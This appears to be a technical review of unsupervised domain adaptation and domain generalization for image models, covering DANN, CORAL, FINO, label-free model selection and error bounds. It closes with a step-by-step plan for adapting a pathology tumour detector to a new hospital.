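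Features that contained no information about the plate would therefore contain almost none about the type of cell, which the model needs to locate a protein within the cell. In the experiments, suppressing plate information lowered the score by 0.5 points and encouraging it raised the score by 0.3, both within the variation between runs. The entropies, however, do not depend on training, so a team can calculate them from its records in a few minutes before deciding what to align.

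FINO's best features also contain domain information. A nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the cell type from them about 75% of the time, down from 87% after self-supervised training alone.

### A large backbone is not enough

Gardès and colleagues repeated the adaptation experiments with SigLIP2, a ViT-L trained on images and text as CLIP is:

| SigLIP2 | iWildCam | FMoW | HPA |
|---|---|---|---|
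| Frozen probe | 11.3 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
| DINO adaptation | 16.9 | 35.1 | 45.7 |
| FINO | 21.4 | 36.8 | 47.3 |

On iWildCam, the frozen probe scored 40 points lower with SigLIP2 than with DINOv3, although both are ViT-L networks. The SigLIP2 probe barely beat a ViT-L trained from random weights, which scored 10.1. Adaptation added at most 10 points to either network, so the choice of pretrained network mattered far more. On HPA, adaptation mattered more than the choice of network. The two frozen probes differed by only 4 points, while DINO adaptation added about 18 points to DINOv3 and 8 to SigLIP2. Metadata again helped on every dataset.

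This doesn't rule out image-text pretraining for wildlife, since Gao and colleagues got 45.5 on the same test by fine-tuning CLIP with targeted augmentation. Some of SigLIP2's deficit may come from the training recipe, because its runs reused the settings for DINOv3 and there is no fine-tuned SigLIP2 for comparison. A team considering a frozen probe should still try more than one backbone before concluding that it needs adaptation.

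### Cells from new laboratories

*BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) tested DANN and CORAL on another microscopy task and did report the spread over three runs. The model has to identify which of 2,000 chemical compounds a laboratory applied to the cells in an image. Eight laboratories supply images for training, a ninth for choosing settings, and four others for testing. The network is a small ResNet18, so this is not a test of a large backbone. DANN and CORAL aligned features across the training laboratories without using images from the test laboratories, so they were tested on domain generalization.

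The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets for all compounds. Each control compound has thousands of training images, and each reference compound has about 80.

| Method | All compounds | 8 control compounds | 293 reference compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.5 (1.5) | 46.5 | 1.2 |
| DANN | 17.0 (1.1) | 46.5 | 0.3 |
| CORAL | 20.1 (0.6) | 50.2 | 3.4 |
| AdaBN | 24.4 (0.5) | 64.6 | 1.9 |
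| ARM-BN | 26.0 (0.2) | 66.5 | 3.5 |

CORAL improved on the baseline by 2.6 points, which is almost three standard errors, and nearly tripled accuracy on the reference compounds. Topf and colleagues' statement that domain-invariant training did not improve on the baseline is true only of DANN.

AdaBN, which RLSbench calls BN-adapt, gained more overall. Here it adjusts the network to each test plate separately, and ARM-BN also trains the network with this adjustment applied. Both use unlabelled test images, which DANN and CORAL did not have here, so the ranking does not show that aligning to the target would do worse. Vision transformers such as DINOv3 normally have no batch normalization layers, so AdaBN does not apply to them directly.

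Training was still needed with a general-purpose model. Given the candidate compounds, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 41 of 46,150 images to the right compound, about as many as guessing would.

### Pathology models and the hospital signature

Pathology has its own large backbones, pretrained on tissue slides. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on tissue from 34 medical centres and found that all were sensitive to differences between centres that have nothing to do with disease, even though many such models are pretrained on slides from several hospitals. Correcting the features afterwards reduced the resulting diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them.

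DANN can remove much of this signature. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) froze ten pathology models and an ordinary ResNet-50. Zhang then trained a small layer on top of each, using a disease classifier and a gradient-reversed hospital classifier. For UNI2-h, one of the best pathology models, accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 79% to 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common hospitals. Accuracy at distinguishing two types of breast cancer stayed at 92%.

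The experiment shows that alignment did little harm, but it doesn't show a benefit. The same four hospitals appear in both the training and test data, so the experiment couldn't test whether reducing hospital information helps on a new hospital. The dataset is also small, with 4,029 patches from at most 80 slides. It is unclear whether the 19% comes from the classifier that the layer was trained to fool. A new classifier trained on the finished features might recover more hospital information, as Shen and colleagues found for DANN's features on DomainNet.

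#### Matching tissue instead of distributions

A laboratory can scan the same slide on several machines to get pairs of images that show identical tissue in different colours. Training a network to give both images similar features reduces the effect of the scanner without any risk of matching tumours to normal tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies this idea to pathology models. It uses tiles from the same position under different stains and scanners, and trains only a small set of added weights.

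Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten pathology models to reduce the effect of scanners and stains. The models' average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on the robustness index that Kömen and colleagues use, which measures whether an image's nearest neighbours share its biology or its hospital. Their average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6. The researchers work for a company that develops such models, and they acknowledge that the index does not directly measure accuracy at a new hospital.

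They also argue that CORAL-style alignment can only partly remove differences between scanners. In one model, changing the scanner seemed to shift every image's final features by about the same amount, which a simple correction could undo. But after fine-tuning, the model was better at recognizing the same tissue across scanners from much earlier layers onwards, which suggests that the problem begins well before the final layer. They did not test CORAL itself. Their argument applies to correcting the output of a frozen network, whereas Deep CORAL trains every layer and could in principle change the early ones too.

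#### A gain that did not survive a new cohort

*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (Hua and Zhou, 2026) gives a rare example of a method with an alignment loss improving results from a frozen pathology model. Its training objective randomizes image style, makes predictions agree across two artificial stainings of the same image, and matches feature means and covariances within each class, similar to CORAL, which matches them without separating the classes. On identical frozen features, the method raised the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 50% is chance, from 92.3% to 93.4%. The result does not isolate the effect of the alignment term, and the five "hospitals" were recoloured copies of a single image collection.

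The performance of every method Hua and Zhou tried fell to chance on images from 150 patients at other institutions. They attribute this to magnification, because the new images showed the tissue at a different scale and none of the methods accounted for that. Their earlier test, a simulated change of stain, covered only the part of the shift they already knew about.

Labelled examples from the new setting can help when a better backbone is not enough. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. Even the best models lost 6% to 10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions, but adding a small number of those slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss.

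### Why invariant features can fall short

Diaz and colleagues back up their argument about invariant features of medical scans with a short proof. Let $Y$ be the label, $X_s$ the stable features and $X_u$ the raw scan. If the scan carries some information about the label that the stable features lack, then in every environment $e$, such as a hospital or a type of scanner,

$$H_e(Y\mid X_s,X_u)<H(Y\mid X_s)$$

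so the best predictor that uses both inputs is less uncertain than the best one that uses only the stable features. The inequality follows almost directly from the assumption. It also compares the best predictors for each environment, and a team without target labels cannot fit the best predictor for a new hospital. The extra information is there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model trained elsewhere will use it correctly.

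Their experiments suggest that it often can. They trained models on the scan and the stable features together, hiding half the input channels at random, and compared them with models trained on the stable features alone. The combination had the higher validation score on five of six segmentation datasets. It scored 3.5 points higher on prostate scans from different sites, where the images look fairly similar, and 5.9 points higher on abdominal scans from a different imaging phase. On brain vessels, where the shift was from CT to MRI, the stable features alone scored 0.7 points higher. Discarding everything that changes between domains may do little harm when the raw images have almost nothing in common, and more when they still share useful detail. DANN and CORAL were not tested, so how much useful detail they would discard on these scans is unknown.

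## Choosing a method when the target has no labels

Without target labels, a team cannot detect negative transfer, where alignment lowers accuracy on the target. If DANN matches target images from a new hospital to source images of the wrong class, its training losses can still be low and its accuracy on held-out source images high. Most published gains come from experiments that used target labels to tune each method, and choosing settings without those labels can lose more accuracy than alignment adds. A team should therefore treat alignment as one candidate among several, and adopt it only if it beats ordinary training when both are tested on a small labelled sample from the target.

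### What selection costs

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined how 49 papers from leading conferences had chosen their models. Of the 35 papers with public code, 33 had code that used target labels in some form. Six papers named a label-free selection rule, but the code for five of them used target labels.

They then reimplemented methods from 20 papers and tested them on 19 source-target pairs from Office-31, Office-Home and a pair of digit datasets. On each pair, every method started from the same ERM model and got 100 random draws of its settings. Accuracy comes from target images that the methods had not trained on. With target labels to choose the settings, the averages were:

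| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| CORAL | 83.2 | 63.2 |
| MCD | 84.3 | 61.9 |
| CDAN | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| DANN | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| MCC | 87.9 | 69.8 |
| MCC with DANN | 88.7 | 69.6 |

DANN beat ERM by 5.4 and 3.1 points, and the best method beat DANN by only 2.0 and 4.1. Papers from 2021 had suggested much larger differences. On the Office-Home pair with the widest gap, they reported the best method an average of 20.3 points above DANN, while the largest gap Musgrave and colleagues found was 7.9. All methods used the same optimizer and batch size, which may have reduced the performance of some.

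The researchers next used three label-free scores to choose the method, settings and checkpoint on 11 of the pairs. The scores were information maximization, deep embedded validation (DEV) and soft neighbourhood density (SND). Because SND seemed to rank models backwards, they also tried it with the sign reversed. The table averages the published accuracies over the 11 pairs. The middle column excludes models whose source accuracy was below 98% of ERM's.

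| Selection score | All models | Models with high source accuracy | Choice with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information maximization | 68.2 | 68.7 | 82.6 |
| DEV | 3.1 | 67.5 | 82.4 |
| SND | 3.2 | 3.2 | 82.2 |
| SND, reversed | 44.2 | 63.8 | 82.2 |

Even the best of these choices was about 14 points worse than choosing with target labels. ERM, which does not adapt, averaged 71.5% on the same 11 pairs, so a team that relied on any of the scores would, on average, have done better not to adapt. ERM's accuracy was measured on held-out target images and the other accuracies on images that the methods adapted to, but elsewhere in the study this difference changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

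Less accuracy is lost when the method is fixed in advance and only its settings are chosen. For DANN, the average loss was 5.5 points with DEV, 9.3 with information maximization and 11.5 with SND. Even the smallest loss is about equal to DANN's advantage over ERM on Office-31. MCC with DEV lost 3.3 points, about half of MCC's advantage, and its losses varied less across domain pairs. A method that is easy to tune without labels may therefore be a better choice than one with a higher published score.

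### How the scores mislead

The simplest label-free score is the average entropy of the model's predictions on the target, which is low when the model is confident. A model that confidently labels every patch "tumour" gets a perfect score even if many of the patches are healthy.

Information maximization is meant to prevent this by also rewarding varied predictions. If $p_i$ is the vector of class probabilities for target image $i$, and $H$ is entropy, the score is

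$$\mathrm{IM}=H\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\Bigr)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i)$$

The first term is largest when the model predicts every class equally often, and the second is small when each prediction is confident. If half the patches at a hospital show tumour and alignment has swapped the two classes, the model's predictions are all wrong, but they are confident and balanced, so it scores $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the highest possible with two classes.

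The score is also biased when classes are unequal. If 90% of the target patches show tumour, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores only 0.33. A classifier that confidently labels half the patches normal scores 0.69, although at least 40% of its predictions are wrong.

The model with swapped classes scores 100% on source validation accuracy, which doesn't involve the target. Musgrave and colleagues found that models with low source accuracy also did badly on the target, but that high source accuracy didn't guarantee good target performance. Source accuracy is useful for discarding broken models, as in the middle column of the table, but much less useful for choosing among the rest.

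DEV gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, which is meant to make source accuracy more relevant. It gets the weights from a classifier that separates the two domains using the model's features. If DANN has made the domains impossible to tell apart, all the weights are equal and carry no information about the target. DEV also divides by the variance of the weights, so its scores can become very large when the weights barely vary. Without the filter on source accuracy, DEV mostly picked models that did no better than guessing.

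SND measures how closely each target feature vector resembles many others, assuming that good features form dense clusters. It can therefore favor a model that maps every image to the same point. On all 11 pairs, SND picked models about as well as guessing, with or without the filter.

### Other data and a wider set of scores

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou et al., 2024) extended the comparison to text, tables and brain signals. It tested 20 methods that work on fixed features, and several deep methods, on 51 source-target pairs. Circular validation correlated best with target accuracy, at 0.71, followed by importance-weighted source accuracy at 0.56 and MixVal, which checks predictions on mixtures of target examples, at 0.34. Entropy, DEV and SND had almost no correlation with target accuracy.

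Circular validation adapts a model from source to target, labels the target data with that model, uses those labels to adapt back from target to source, and checks how many of the source labels it recovers. It can't detect swapped classes, because the second adaptation can swap them back. The correlation of 0.71 was computed across easy and hard datasets together, so it probably overstates how useful the score is for choosing between two settings on one dataset. When the circular validation score or the importance-weighted score was close to 1, actual accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

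With label-free tuning, DANN raised accuracy from 77% to 79% on Office-31 and from 58% to 59% on Office-Home. On brain signals it lowered accuracy from 54% to 41%, although Lalou and colleagues write in their paper's text that DANN improved on every dataset. These results may still be optimistic, because they used target accuracy to choose a label-free score for each method. They also ran the deep methods on a single split of the data.

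The original form of CORAL, which applies one linear transformation to fixed features, was safer. It matched or beat ERM on all eight real datasets, with gains of 7 points on brain signals and 14 on newsgroup posts. But on simulated data in which only the class frequencies changed, it reduced accuracy from 85% to 70%. A team that tries it should first check whether class frequencies have changed.

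### A bound on target error

Instead of ranking models, a team can ask how bad one particular model could be on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, do this with a second classifier, the critic. For a model $h$ and a critic $h'$, let $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ be how often the two disagree on source and target images. The disagreement discrepancy is

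$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h')$$

If the critic were the true labelling, this would be exactly the increase in the model's error from source to target. The truth is unknown, so they train a critic to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. They then assume that the true labelling has no larger a discrepancy than this critic. With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples held out for measurement, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

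$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\hat\epsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}$$

where hats mark measured values. Suppose a tumour detector has 5% error on the source, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source patches and 18% of target patches. With 10,000 patches from each domain and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is 3.4 points, so the target error is at most $5+15+3.4=23.4\%$.

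The critic is a linear classifier that takes as input either the model's features or its logits, the scores for each class before conversion to probabilities. Using logits gives a tighter bound but a weaker critic. Rosenfeld and Garg tested both on 11 image datasets, including Camelyon17 and FMoW, and compared them with methods that estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, such as average thresholded confidence (ATC). The table gives the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted, and the average difference between true and predicted error in points.

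| Prediction | ERM, FixMatch and BN-adapt: share | Distance | DANN and CDAN: share | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 30% | 6.7 | 18% | 8.4 |
| Bound from logits | 99% | 15.0 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Bound from features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |

ATC was closer on average, but it usually underestimated the error. The bound from logits almost always held for the models trained without a domain classifier, but it failed for a quarter of the DANN and CDAN models.

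Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure. A critic with a large discrepancy can separate source from target, since it agrees with the model mostly on one domain and disagrees mostly on the other. DANN trains its features to prevent that separation, which makes such a critic harder to find. In the example with swapped classes, each point in feature space holds equal shares of source and target patches, so every critic disagrees with the model equally often in both domains and the discrepancy is zero. The bound is therefore close to zero, while the true error is 100%.

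The bound is therefore a poor way to choose between ERM and DANN. Even the feature-based version, which held in every case, was about 9 points tighter for the adversarial models, so comparing bounds would favour them. The bound is more useful as a warning about a model trained without an adversarial loss.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a separate problem with more than two classes. The loss that trains the critic compares the model's chosen class with the average of the others, and minimizing it can fail to produce the largest discrepancy, which makes the bound too optimistic. Their replacement loss is $-\log(1-q_y)$, where $q_y$ is the probability the critic gives to the model's chosen class. It penalizes the critic only for giving probability to that class, and training with it produced the larger discrepancy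 in almost 80% of 130 cases. With two classes the losses are equivalent, so a detector that separates tumour from normal tissue is unaffected.

Even with the new loss, the bound failed more often than it should when $\delta$ was small. Some of those failures may be due to the DANN and CDAN models among the 130 cases.

The same idea can also be used to detect harmful shifts, by checking whether a critic disagrees with the model more on new data than on fresh source data. On heart-disease records with five levels of severity, Marchant and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.91 for detecting a harmful shift from only 10 unlabelled target records, compared with 0.82 for the older loss. With 50 records, both were above 0.99. This check doesn't show whether DANN would fix the problem.

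### Alternatives without an alignment loss

Several methods are designed to preserve what a backbone learned in pretraining instead of matching the source and target domains. They need no target images, and most add few settings to tune.

**Linear probing before fine-tuning** trains the classifier on frozen features first, then updates the whole network. A classifier with random weights makes large errors at first, and correcting them can damage good features. With DINOv3, this order gave a modest gain on FMoW.

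**Weight averaging**, known as WiSE-FT when applied to image-text models, fine-tunes the network and then mixes its weights with the original ones:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra compute. A team without target labels has to fix $\alpha$ in advance or choose it on a held-out source domain.

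**Contrastive fine-tuning**, or FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), fine-tunes CLIP with the same loss used in pretraining and turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a zebra". The method requires a backbone with a text encoder.

AutoFT requires a small labelled set from a shifted distribution, which need not be the target distribution. It searches for a combination of losses and training settings that works well on that set.

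**Targeted augmentation**, such as varying stain colours, requires knowledge of the shift rather than more data.

The table brings together WILDS scores for these methods, with DANN for comparison:

| Method | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DINOv3 | – | 43.4 | 40.5 |
| DINOv3, classifier first | – | – | 44.1 |
| DINOv3 with DANN | – | 38.5 | 46.2 |
| Frozen DINOv3 with a probe | – | 51.4 | 45.0 |
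| AutoFT | – | – | 51.8 |
| CLIP with targeted augmentation | 97.1 | 45.5 | – |
| FINO | – | 52.9 | 53.3 |

FINO has the highest scores here on iWildCam and FMoW, and Gardès and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier specialised system in their comparison on each dataset. The systems differed in pretraining data and tuning, so FINO's 1.5-point lead over AutoFT on FMoW doesn't show that metadata is better than a learned fine-tuning recipe. DANN scores well below both. On iWildCam, a frozen backbone scores within 1.5 points of the best result.

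These scores also depend on labelled validation data from domains outside the training set, which WILDS supplies. A team with labelled data from several sites can imitate this by leaving one site out of training and using it for validation.

### What a few target labels buy

Even a few target labels can show that a model has swapped the classes, and recent theory provides a rough guide to how many a team needs.

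In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026), a team trains several candidate models on the source and then uses a small labelled target sample to choose or combine them. The proofs cover linear regression with squared error. If $\Delta$ is now the gap in target error between the good candidates and the bad ones, and $M$ is the number of candidates that survive a first screening, then about

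$$n\approx\frac{\log M}{\Delta}$$

labels are enough, up to constants and a minimum that depends on the number of features. With two candidates, no procedure can reliably do better than the $1/\Delta$ rate. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled sample can require a number of labels that grows as $1/\Delta^2$, so a gap one tenth as large may need 100 times as many labels instead of 10.

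The procedure first fits a model to the target labels alone and discards candidates that differ too much from it, which protects against negative transfer. It then averages the remaining candidates and repeatedly drops those far from the average. Good candidates are easier to tell from bad ones when the shift is large. In a simulation with four input features, increasing the number of labels from four to eight eliminated most of the procedure's errors.

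They also tested it on images from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with adjustable lamps and filters. The task was to predict the brightness of the lamps from frozen CLIP features. The source data came from three camera set-ups. They trained a linear model on every combination of these set-ups with each of ERM, IRM and Group DRO, which gave 21 candidates.

The three models trained on all the source data were very similar, and all had large errors on the target. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to having too few different source set-ups and to features rich enough to fit all of them. When one model already fits every source domain, a loss that penalizes unequal performance across those domains changes the model little. More such losses would not have helped, but a few target labels did. As the number of labels grew, Kostin and colleagues' procedure moved from the best source-trained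 candidate towards a model trained on the target. Picking the candidate with the lowest error sometimes did worse than using the target labels alone.

The experiment covered one regression task with five runs. It is a reason to collect target labels before trying another domain generalization loss, but it is weak evidence about DANN with target images, because neither IRM nor Group DRO matches source features to target features.

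### A hospital with three labelled sites

Suppose a team has labelled slides from three hospitals and unlabelled slides from a fourth, where it wants to use a tumour detector. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so that the team has a usable model from the start. The order is a judgement, because none of these studies tested the whole sequence.

#### Build two baselines

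The team trains a probe on a frozen pathology backbone and also fine-tunes a network with ERM and stain augmentation. It needs both because either can perform much better than the other, as DINOv3's results on wildlife and microscope images showed. Augmentation matters as much as the backbone, since Qu and Xie's colour changes alone brought an ordinary network to 90.5% on Camelyon17.

The team chooses settings by training on two hospitals, testing on the third, and rotating. Suppose the probe scores 92%, 89% and 83% on the three held-out hospitals, and the fine-tuned network scores 94%, 90% and 77%. The averages are only a point apart, but the probe's worst result is 6 points better. That makes it the more cautious default, though giving priority to the worst hospital is a judgement. Three hospitals are also too few to predict performance at a fourth with confidence. On iWildCam, even results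 from a larger set of validation cameras only weakly predicted test performance.

#### Check the class frequencies

Next, the team estimates what share of patches at the fourth hospital contain tumour, using the baseline's predictions and its known error rates. If this share differs a lot from the share at the source hospitals, alignment is riskier, though resampling, as in RLSbench, can often reduce the damage.

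A change in staining can distort the estimate, so comparing it with the hospital's records of positive and negative cases is sensible, though these count patients rather than patches. If the two disagree strongly, the team should postpone alignment until it has some labels.

#### Adapt the backbone without labels

The team can then continue self-supervised training on slides from all four hospitals and fit a new probe. The main evidence for this step is SwAV's 9-point lead over ERM on Camelyon17, where ERM started from random weights. The gain could be much smaller for a pathology backbone, which has already learned from many slides. Self-supervised adaptation also slightly lowered DINOv3's score on wildlife. Trying this step before alignment is reasonable because the evidence for it on tumour slides is more consistent, but the team must judge whether it is worth the computing time.

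#### Add alignment as a candidate

On tumour slides, DANN did much worse than ERM in the WILDS 2.0 study but much better in RLSbench, so it is worth testing before deployment.

The team should compare only a few candidates, perhaps one DANN model and one linear CORAL correction on the frozen features, and include small alignment weights so that DANN can stay close to ERM. It can discard any model whose source accuracy is below 98% of ERM's, the threshold used by Musgrave and colleagues. It should not use entropy, information maximization or the disagreement bound to choose among the remaining models. The theory supports limiting the number of candidates, but the exact list is a judgement.

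#### Label a small sample

Finally, a pathologist labels patches from the fourth hospital. To compare two models, the pathologist only needs to label the patches on which they disagree, because on all the others both models are right or both are wrong. If the models disagree on a share $d$ of patches and differ in accuracy by $g$, the standard error of the measured difference from $n$ random patches is

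$$\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the probe and DANN disagree on 15% of patches. The team needs about 240 random patches for a 5-point difference in accuracy to equal two standard errors, and only the 35 or so on which the methods disagree need labels. A 2-point difference would take about 1,500 patches and 225 labels. These numbers assume independent patches, but patches from one slide resemble one another, so the sample should cover many patients and will probably need to be larger than calculated here.

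The team also needs to know whether the winning model is good enough to use, so the pathologist has to label a random sample of all the patches, including those on which the models agree. If the sample has 200 patches and the model's accuracy is 85%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. If DANN does not clearly win, keeping the simpler baseline is a cautious judgement call, because the next batch of slides may differ again.

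Musgrave and colleagues argue that a team with any target labels should train on them instead of using them only for validation. Doing so makes sense after the comparison, because training on a small number of slides from new institutions removed much of the accuracy loss in the study of soft-tissue tumours. The team should still keep some patients out of training so that it can tell whether the retrained model is better than the one it replaces.
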